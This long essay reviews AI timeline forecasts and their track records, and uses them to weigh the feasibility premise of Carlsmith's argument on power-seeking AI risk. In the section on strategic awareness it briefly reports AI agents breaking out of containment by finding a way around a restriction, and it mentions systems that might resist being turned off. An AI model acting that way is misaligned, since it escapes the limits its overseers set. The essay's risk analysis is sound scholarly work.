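The simple extrapolations agree more closely with one another, but they rely heavily on data from one company, Anthropic, and some of that data is based on its staff's impressions. If the staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several forecasts in the table will be too early for the same reason.

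### Objections to the forecast

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores and found that a one-off jump fits them well, if the later models also improve 1.63 times as fast as the earlier ones. The jump came with Mythos, a family of larger models. If much of the gain came from a single step up in size, extending the steep line through 2027 overstates what will follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that a jump alone was a fair reading of the public models but that Anthropic's unreleased ones rule it out. dprkay's version survives that reply, because it includes a faster trend as well.

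Davidson accepts that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure of what happens next. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026), he asks whether progress would keep accelerating if computing power stayed fixed. Anthropic's experience counts against economists who thought a shortage of computing power would keep extra research labour from helping much. The shortage could still become severe later, when AI systems propose far more experiments than a company can run. Davidson thinks whether progress would keep accelerating could go either way, and describes himself as less bullish than the AI Futures group. His doubt matters more for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 than for the superhuman AI researcher, because reaching both so close together requires progress to stay very fast after research is automated.

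Naam's comparison with real work points to the weakest part of the new forecast, but doesn't directly refute it, because the forecast relies more on measured research progress than on time horizons. A superhuman AI researcher has to decide which questions are worth studying, and models did worst on this kind of work in METR's November results. In September, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial advance on verifiable tasks but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The disagreement should narrow soon. If models still cannot design a useful evaluation by mid-2027, the group's dates will look much too early.

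Few other forecasters expect anything so fast. The LEAP experts' answers from spring 2026 imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. LEAP's definition of AGI requires less ability than top-expert-dominating AI, though it adds conditions about sale, price and a panel's agreement. The experts answered six months before METR's report, but the timing is unlikely to explain all of the difference between 20% by 2039 and at least 35% before 2028.

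### What the Metaculus crowd is forecasting

Anyone can make predictions on Metaculus, and the site combines them into one forecast, giving recent predictions more weight. Its two best-known AGI questions are about when developers will publicly announce a single system that can pass a fixed list of tests.

| | "Weak" AGI question | "Strong" AGI question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test in text | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and sound |
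| Knowledge and reasoning | Resolving ambiguous pronouns; school-level mathematics | At least 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average |
| Practical skill | Learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Assembling a complicated model car with a robot; solving programming problems |

A question resolves to the date when a system demonstrates every ability on the question's list, or when its developers credibly state that it has them all. The date therefore depends on the ability that takes longest to achieve. It could also be delayed if a laboratory built a system that could pass every test but never checked whether it could learn an old video game.

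Sarma and colleagues report that the forecasts for both questions moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, or around 2030. They find the shift notable because it includes the question that requires robotics. When Carlsmith consulted Metaculus in April 2021, the median date for AGI was 2038.

Passing the tests on the strong list looks easier than building an APS system. But APS systems could come first, because they don't need to imitate a person or build a model car, and a government could develop one in secret. The Metaculus date is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the date for APS systems.

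### Closer to agents, further from prices

The AI Futures milestones are much closer to what Carlsmith described than HLMI, whose definition doesn't mention planning. To run a research programme, an AI system has to set intermediate goals, choose experiments and change course when they fail. Scientific research is also on Carlsmith's list of tasks that give power, so a superhuman AI researcher would very probably have both advanced capability and agentic planning. METR's longer tasks, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new fault, also require many steps toward a goal.

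Strategic awareness is harder to infer. A model that can plan a year of experiments has probably learned enough about companies and governments to work out how more computing power would help it, but neither time horizons nor the milestones test this.

None of these forecasts includes a price. A company might prefer its AI researchers to the best human team even if the AI cost ten times as much, because it works faster. Top-expert-dominating AI and the Metaculus questions also set no cost limit, unlike HLMI. This omission hardly matters on the most generous reading of "financially feasible", because if a company is using a superhuman AI researcher it has built, somebody could evidently pay for it. A stricter reading needs a separate forecast of how fast running costs will fall.

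## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Nobody can score a forecast for 2070 yet, but many people who gave dates for HLMI or AGI also forecast nearer events, such as the next year's benchmark scores, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. Most forecasters underestimated what AI systems would be able to do, especially in mathematics. On wider effects, such as employment and public concern, they were about right or expected too much.

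### The surveys of 2016 and 2022

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach the same 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded both sets of answers soon after GPT-4 came out. The 2016 researchers did very well. Their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others, and only one result fell outside their 90% range. (They had been almost sure that AI would by then beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*.)

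The researchers surveyed in 2022 made poor forecasts. AI reached nine of the milestones before the median forecast dates, and the researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. AI had already reached some of them before the survey. For example, an AI system beat top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey, when researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

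Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, whatever year it is. If they always did this, a survey six years later would produce dates six years later, whereas if they had settled views about each milestone, the dates would not move. The typical date moved by three years. So the success of the 2016 survey may owe a lot to luck, because "five to ten years" happened to be a good answer for medium problems in 2016 and a bad one in 2022.

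The 2022 researchers were also poor at predicting the order of milestones. The correlation between the predicted and actual orders was only 0.1 to 0.2, where random guessing would give about 0. This weakens any inference from one milestone to another, such as that HLMI must be close because AI has done something very hard.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 questions from its tournament on existential risk, four of them about what AI would achieve. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the actual result.

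| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Both experts and superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were much further off. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', but better language models explain all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four.

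The superforecasters' tendency to expect little change served them better on green technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups were too optimistic, which shows that forecasts do not always underestimate new technology. Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the experts' lead on AI does not make them better forecasters in general.

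Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules, so this is only a modest argument for trusting trend lines about AI.

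### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most heard about it through the site's newsletter or posts on X. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did. Epoch AI compared the AI Digest survey's median forecasts with the results.

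| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
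| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though the one for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it, and these errors largely cancelled out in the combined median.

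The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. Many respondents expected the three companies' revenue to double or triple. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and tripling it would have given $19.2 billion, far below the $30.4 billion they reached. Respondents also gave ranges that they considered 80% likely to contain the result. Only 58% of these ranges did so for revenue, compared with 87% for SWE-Bench Verified.

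Over all seven questions, about 77% of those ranges contained the result, so this group had a fair idea of its own uncertainty. Some other forecasters do worse. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, asked readers for 90% ranges on questions about AI in 2027. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that no result could fall within more than half of them.

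### LEAP on coding and long tasks

LEAP's panellists expected slower progress and made larger errors. Late in 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% when the institute published the forecasts.

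Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%. Whichever figure is right, the forecast for 2026 was far too low. The jump was real but smaller than the percentages suggest. The benchmark's problems change over time, and a reader of the institute's article pointed out that this set had only 15 hard ones, so a score of 33% means five solved problems and 53% would mean eight. When the survey opened, no model had solved more than one, but four models had solved three different problems between them.

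The forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon were soon out of date. When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

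The panel seems to have underestimated how fast the horizon would grow. By METR's estimate, the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019. Starting from 1.5 hours on the day the survey opened, it would reach about 3.7 hours by the end of December at that pace, and the panel's medians were slightly below even this. At METR's estimates of the pace since 2023 and since 2024, it would reach 5.8 hours and almost 11 hours respectively.

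Todd, who sits on the panel, made a milder version of the same mistake. In early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as small, though on a trend of steady doublings it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

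In December 2024, AI researchers gave 2054 as their median date for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI solved one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, 21 months later. Before that, people had solved one of the seven problems since the prize began in 2000.

Other groups also thought such an early solution unlikely. In 2025 LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (Murphy and colleagues). They disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less (Sarma and colleagues). Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median date from 17 forecasters was December 2035, but that question counts only a proof that the AI produces independently and a journal publishes.

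Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came closest. At the beginning of 2025 he said that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and later press coverage suggested that it was the one about fluid flow. A different company solved that problem, within a few months of the date he had suggested.

The exact wording of LEAP's question makes its forecasts look worse than they were. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a solution counts only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts it. The institute waits at least two years after a journal or similar outlet publishes the proof. Mayland therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

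The answer for 2027 will be "no", because nobody had published a solution by the end of 2025. Mayland's Brier score will be 0.02², or 0.0004, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst. Someone who foresaw OpenAI's solution but ignored the two-year rule and answered 90% will score 0.81. We can't tell how many panellists gave low answers because of the rule and how many because they doubted that AI could do the mathematics. The AI Impacts question had no such rule, so the 28-year error there was clearly a mistake about what AI could do.

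Mathematicians, like AI researchers, were surprised by AI's progress. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to a large collection of open problems, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses. Tim Santens called the results "almost unbelievable" and had considered one of them "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that the solutions to two very different problems both used a technique he had used himself.

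Todd attributes his error to expecting a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea. In mathematics, that gap turned out to be small. Many other forecasters were probably wrong for the same reason.

### Company leaders and revenue

Todd compared several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months usually happened within six to eighteen months.

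*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, reports a much worse record for public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the Olympiad gold medal came true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions and counts anything late as a miss, so a leader who is always six months too early would score zero, even though Todd's rule would treat that leader as a useful guide. Five cases are also very few, and one of them, about radiologists, came from the researcher Geoffrey Hinton and was due in 2021.

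Todd's ranking covers a period when AI progress sped up, which favours anyone who habitually predicts fast progress. In a slow period, the forecasters now at the top might come last. Still, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which many readers took for an extreme scenario.

Todd also reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, and that the total had reached $100 billion by July. The July figure may be too high. In October, Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion lower than the $70 billion in earlier press reports, because the earlier figure counted sales through partners in full. If the July total also counted those sales in full, the real figure was nearer $80 billion.

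The forecast was still too low. Anthropic's securities filing shows revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, and The Next Web reported $10 billion for OpenAI, a combined annual rate of $108 billion. Anthropic counts partner sales in full, so exactly how low the forecast was depends on accounting. *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue. Its scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

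### What forecasters got right

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd finds they were right. AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern. Some thought job losses would push technology up the list of national worries, but this had barely happened by the end of 2025.

Because adoption takes time, steady employment is not evidence that AI abilities have grown slowly. GDP and employment also rarely change suddenly, so it is easy to predict correctly that neither will change much over a year or two. The success of such predictions is weak evidence that forecasts of small effects in 2045 are right.

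### From next year to 2070

Accurate short-range forecasts do not show that the same people's long-range forecasts are right. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that AI Digest's respondents were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for HLMI was 2030, so "naively" HLMI is on track for 2030. But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did just as well on the benchmark questions, so the results support their later dates equally. Their average score was 0.059, against −0.014 for the others, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2.

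People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how far a high score brings us towards a machine that can do real jobs, which no benchmark result can settle.

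The same caution applies to forecasts of risk. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their views about catastrophes by 2100. A better test will come in 2030, when another set of questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

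Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how quickly this skill declines on less ordinary ones. Nobody knows this about people either, and the arrival of APS systems is about as unusual as any question forecasters face.

### Should long-range forecasts move earlier?

In his earlier essay, Alexander argued against making forecasters' long-range dates sooner to correct for any tendency to underestimate AI. He wrote that people on each side tend to see bias only in the other, and that the forecasters have already tried to allow for their own. A reader who adjusts the forecasters' dates replaces the judgement of hundreds of people with a quick guess.

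That argument was stronger when he made it. Since then, the tournament forecasts, LEAP's coding and time-horizon forecasts, and the Millennium Prize forecasts have all underestimated progress, so the bias is no longer just one side's suspicion. For forecasts of the same kind, such as next year's score on a test with checkable answers, it now makes sense to predict more progress than the typical panel does.

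The case for moving forecasts earlier is weaker for dates decades away. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra scored ten forecasts she had made in January about what AI could do by the end of the year. By August, AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, somewhat ahead in video games, and roughly on track in making videos and organizing events. She estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. But she did not automatically raise her probabilities for the most extreme milestones, because she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

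Suppose a forecaster put a milestone 24 years away, and progress is 40% faster than assumed. If the faster pace lasts and applies to everything the milestone requires, the wait falls to 24 ÷ 1.4, or about 17 years. If half of the wait comes from abilities that aren't improving faster than assumed, such as judgement that can't be checked automatically, the wait falls only to 12 ÷ 1.4 + 12, or about 21 years. The size of the shift depends on which abilities the milestone needs, and forecasters disagree about which those are.

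The age of a forecast also matters. Moving the dates in a 2022 forecast earlier accounts for evidence the forecasters did not have. LEAP's panellists had seen much of that evidence by the spring of 2026, so applying the full correction to their dates would count it twice. Forecast dates can also move back and forth when people react to each piece of news. Metaculus users cut about 20 years from their date for an easy version of AGI after GPT-3, added 15 back for no obvious reason, then cut the date again in April 2022.

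A reasonable adjustment is to give early dates more weight while still treating late ones as possible. This raises the probability of the feasibility premise only a little for someone who already gave it 80%, but it should matter more to someone who gave it 10% or 25% because machines seemed so far from doing original research.

### Does an APS system already exist?

Carlsmith's premise is about what will be possible by 2070, so it would already be true if a system built in 2026 met his definition.

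| Part of the premise | Status in late 2026 | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | Probably met | Whether the tasks at which AI beats the best people give anyone power |
| Agentic planning | Met at a basic level | Whether plans hold up in long, messy projects |
| Strategic awareness | Disputed | Whether systems use what they know about power when they plan |
| Financial feasibility | Met for any system that already exists | Whether many buyers must be able to afford it |

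**Capability.** AI has now proved theorems that the best mathematicians could not. Mathematics is part of scientific research, the first item on Carlsmith's list of powerful tasks, though a proof about fluid flow gives its owner little power by itself. AI's forecasting skill may be more useful to a general or an investor, since strategy depends on predicting what others will do, although a good forecaster may still choose badly. AI fails at a lot of research work, such as designing useful evaluations, but the definition requires superiority only at *some* set of powerful tasks.

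**Planning.** Carlsmith thought some game-playing programs already met this condition in 2021, and today's agents plan over far longer periods. Cotra reports that Anthropic's Fable finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play. Real projects are harder, and she is confident that no AI agent has organized a wedding for 100 guests by itself. She isn't sure that one has managed a child's birthday party. An agent that plans such events badly still meets the definition, which requires it to make plans and act on them.

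**Strategic awareness.** Language models can explain quite accurately what more computing power would let a company do, or why a system might resist being turned off. Carlsmith, however, wanted such knowledge to inform the system's own plans, and success at mathematics or video games is no evidence of that. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) counts AI agents breaking out of containment among the old warning signs that have now appeared. This is better evidence, because such an agent has detected a restriction and found a way around it. But it may only have been trying to reach a missing file, without taking into account what wider access would let it do later.

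Companies already run these systems and customers pay for them, so cost would be a serious objection only if the first system to meet the other three conditions needed far more computation than today's systems do.

The three abilities also have to occur in the same system. In 2021 they would probably have been split between programs, with one playing Go and another writing about politics. Now a single general model can attempt a proof, carry out a long task and discuss how governments hold power, so it is harder to argue that no system combines the three.

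No agreed test can settle the matter, mainly because Carlsmith did not specify how much power a task must give, how good the plans must be or how a system must show its awareness. Behaviour is also ambiguous, because a model that never tries to gain control of anything may not understand the advantage of control, or may understand it but have no goal that control would serve.

People also change their standards. Aaronson complains about sceptics who name an achievement that would change their minds, then name a harder one when AI manages it. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have accepted an AI solution to a Millennium problem as a reason to panic. His complaint is fair when someone abandons a test only because AI has passed it. But some old tests were poor, and a machine can prove a great theorem without understanding power.

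Researchers could partly test this by giving people and AI agents the same long project, asking both what they could do with more money, computing power or access, and comparing the answers with what happens when they get it. They could then check whether the agents use those predictions in their plans. A sceptic could still dispute where to set the pass mark, but rejecting the premise itself requires thinking that whatever is missing today will still be missing or unaffordable in 44 years.

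## Using the forecasts as a premise in a risk argument

The large surveys of AI researchers don't cover APS systems, so anyone who cites them in support of the feasibility premise has to infer an answer to Carlsmith's question from a forecast of something else, usually HLMI. The usual argument is that if machines can do every task, somebody can presumably build an APS system, so APS systems must be at least as likely as HLMI.

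### From HLMI to APS systems

HLMI most easily meets the advanced-capability part of the definition, because "every task" includes scientific research, hacking and military strategy. It less clearly requires planning or strategic awareness, since it might consist of thousands of specialized programs that each do one job without any model of the wider world. Carlsmith gives this possibility in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* as one of his main reasons for assigning a 20% chance that nobody will have a strong incentive to build APS systems even if they are feasible.

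But the feasibility premise requires only that somebody *could* build an APS system. If machines do every task, they also run companies and plan military campaigns better than people do, and it is hard to see how they could do that without predicting what rivals will do when they gain or lose power. Carlsmith's definition is also lenient. A group of programs that don't plan individually can count as one planner if treating it as a planner predicts its behaviour well enough. HLMI would therefore very probably make APS systems feasible, though this isn't guaranteed. The full calculation is

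P(APS) = P(HLMI) × P(APS, given HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(APS, given no HLMI)

Suppose a survey gives a 60% chance of HLMI by 2070, and a reader thinks HLMI would make APS systems feasible 95% of the time. The first term is then 57%, the lower bound the survey supports. The second term depends on how likely APS systems are without HLMI, which no survey has measured. The total is 61% if that chance is 10%, 65% (Carlsmith's figure) if it is 20%, and 77% if it is 50%.

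The lower bound also depends on what kind of machines the respondents had in mind. If they pictured machines that do most office work, a reader might think there is only an 80% chance that such machines would make APS systems feasible, which would lower the bound to 48%.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

Researchers answered the HLMI question on the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Carlsmith's premise has no such condition, so a war that destroyed the chip industry in 2035 could make it false. To remove the condition, we need the probability of a disruption and the probability of HLMI if one happens. Suppose researchers give HLMI a 70% chance by 2070 without a disruption, and we think there is a 15% chance of a disruption before then, which would lower the chance of HLMI to 30%. The unconditional probability is 0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 30% = 64%. With the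 same figures for HLMI, the chance of a disruption would have to be 50% to bring the total down to 50%.

Deliberate restrictions are harder to allow for because they depend partly on the forecasts. The AI Futures group's 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially, but a government that believes the forecast might restrict research because of it. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can also speed up what they predict by attracting money and talent. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, became a target that chip companies planned around.

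A forecast of risk can also look too high if readers overlook its conditions. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI exists by 2070. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, so their forecasts imply about a 2.4% chance that AGI will exist by 2070 and cause such a catastrophe by 2200.

### How much agreement is worth

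All the main kinds of forecast have moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues consider this agreement stronger evidence because the methods are independent, but they warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

The sources for the feasibility premise overlap a good deal. Carlsmith drew on a model, a crowd forecast and a survey for his 65% estimate, and his reviewers and the superforecasters were commenting on the report that contains it. Treating all of these as independent evidence for the premise would count some of the same evidence several times.

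Suppose a reader thinks the premise is 50% likely to be true, then hears three forecasts, each twice as likely to be favourable if the premise is true as if it is false. If all three are favourable and independent, the odds that the premise is true rise to 8 to 1, or 89%. If the second and third forecasters only repeat the first, the odds rise to 2 to 1, or 67%.

Large surveys have a similar problem even if nobody copies anyone. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n people's forecasts is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

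n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of any two forecasters in a group have a correlation of 0.2, the 33 superforecasters provide about as much information as 4.5 independent forecasters, and the 1,714 researchers who answered the HLMI question provide about as much as 5. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but if it is anywhere near 0.2, asking a thousand more researchers would add almost no information.

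Forecasters who rely on the same evidence can still be right. If they have all read METR's measurements and those measurements are sound, their forecasts should all move in the same direction. But if the shared evidence contains a mistake, their agreement makes the mistake look like a well-supported fact.

### How much the premise changes the total

| Probability that APS systems are feasible by 2070 | Total risk with Carlsmith's other five numbers |
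|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 40% | 3.2% |
| 80% | 6.3% |
| 99% | 7.8% |

Someone who moves from 10% to 80% on feasibility should think the total risk is eight times as high. Above 80%, further evidence about timing has little effect, since going from 80% to 99% adds only 1.5 percentage points to the total risk. Changes to a later premise can matter much more. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that AI systems which had already caused great damage would go on to disempower humanity. The superforecasters gave 5%, and putting that number into his original calculation lowers the total from 5.1% to 0.6%.

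The answers from Carlsmith's reviewers show the same thing.

| Reviewer | Feasibility | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 10% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% |

Wallace and the software engineer disagreed about feasibility more than almost any other two reviewers, yet they gave the same estimate of overall risk. Thorstad and Kokotajlo nearly agreed on feasibility, but Kokotajlo's estimate of overall risk was more than three million times Thorstad's.

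### Why the other probabilities may not stay fixed

The first of these two tables changes only the feasibility estimate among Carlsmith's six numbers. But evidence that APS systems will arrive sooner is also evidence that people will have less time to make them safe. When Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build, he noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress on the problem. Someone who expects APS systems in 2030 can't count on those fifty years.

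In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gives a 77% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and writes that most of his remaining hope comes from having more time than he expects. Carlsmith asked how this estimate would change if AGI arrived after 2070, and Soares replied that the odds would be much better.

An earlier date also leaves more time for a catastrophe, because all six of Carlsmith's premises have to come true by 2070. If APS systems become feasible in 2068, only two years remain for companies to build and deploy them and for the systems to disempower humanity. The probability of catastrophe by 2070 would then be low even if the systems were extremely dangerous.

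The overall risk therefore depends on when a forecaster expects APS systems, as well as on the probability they give for 2070. In the invented example below, both forecasters put feasibility at 80% and agree on how dangerous each arrival date would be.

| APS systems become feasible | Risk by 2070 if they do | Early forecaster | Late forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 15% | 50% | 10% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 8% | 20% | 20% |
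| 2051 to 2070 | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| **Total risk** | | **9.4%** | **4.6%** |

An early date could also reduce the risk in some ways. Carlsmith observes that timing affects how much we can learn from present-day systems. If APS systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble today's models, so researchers can test safety methods on similar systems beforehand. Systems that arrive in 2065 may work so differently that much of that research is useless. Carlsmith also told Soares that the difficulty of the problem seems largely unrelated to when APS systems arrive. That is reasonable, but even if the problem is equally hard at either date, people would have 35 fewer years to solve it if the systems arrive in 2030 rather than 2065.

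### The multi-stage fallacy

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method would give too low a probability even with the right date. People like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they avoid extreme probabilities. If they give each step about 50%, the product is about 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, whatever the argument is about. Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy and suspects it largely explains Carlsmith's 5%.

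Multiplying the probabilities is valid. The fallacy is to misjudge the later steps, usually by failing to imagine how much we would change our minds if the earlier ones happened. Soares's example is the statistician Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. A candidate who survives the first two stages of a campaign is probably better at campaigning than people thought, and so more likely to survive the later stages.

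This effect can be large. Suppose there is an even chance that we live in a dangerous world, where each of six steps has a 95% chance of happening, or a safe one, where each has a 30% chance. On its own, each step is 62.5% likely, and multiplying the six probabilities gives 6%. But if the first step happens, we are probably in the dangerous world, so the second becomes 79% likely. After that, the third is 89% likely and the fourth 93%. The correct probability that all six happen is 37%.

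Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, a difference in the direction Soares would expect. In a comment on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Kokotajlo says his real view is more pessimistic than the product for reasons related to this fallacy. Soares tried the same test and got 77% with three steps and about 69% with six, which suggests that splitting an argument into more steps can lower a person's estimate even when they are trying to avoid this effect. More recently, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* makes the same charge against a blogger who split the argument into five stages.

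Carlsmith had raised the problem himself in the report. One of his replies is that some claims do require many things to happen, such as the prediction that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. That prediction should get a tiny probability, but a person who judges it as a whole may not notice how much it requires, a point he also makes in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*.

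He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. If he had just been giving each premise a middling probability, the shorter version should have produced a higher number. But this is weak evidence, because he deliberately kept his answers consistent and had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about whether to multiply the probabilities of the conditions for catastrophe or those for survival. Soares offers an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%) and researchers take it seriously and handle it competently (60%). The chance of survival is then 22.5%. Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive even if some of these conditions fail, since a less competent field might still solve an easy problem. The same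 objection applies to his own six premises, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of them are false, but he thinks such cases are rare enough to add only a percentage point or two to the risk.

People who think APS systems are unlikely by 2070 are especially at risk of this fallacy. Someone who puts the chance of feasibility by then at 10% would be very surprised to see APS systems in 2040, and should expect to have been wrong about other things too, perhaps how quickly AI can improve or how well people control it. To estimate the later premises, they have to imagine that this has happened instead of relying on their current views.

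### When medians don't multiply

The superforecasters' median answers to Carlsmith's six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to about 0.2%, but when Good Judgment asked for the overall probability directly, the median was 1%. The gap looks like a clear case of the multi-stage fallacy, but it could also result from using medians, as this two-premise example shows.

| Forecaster | Premise A | Premise B | Product |
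|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Emil | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Fay | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 18% |

Each person has multiplied correctly, and the median of their products is 18%, but multiplying the two medians gives only 9%. With other answers, the product of the medians can be too high instead. Rounding may also explain part of the superforecasters' gap, because people who mean 0.3% may write 1%. To test for the fallacy, we would need to multiply each superforecaster's six answers and compare the result with their direct estimate.

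A similar problem arises when one person is very unsure about the probabilities. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is about 2.1%. The median is the risk we probably face, but someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the mean, because most of the expected harm comes from the less likely case. Bates prefers the geometric mean of odds, but accepts in the comments that there is a reasonable argument for simple means.

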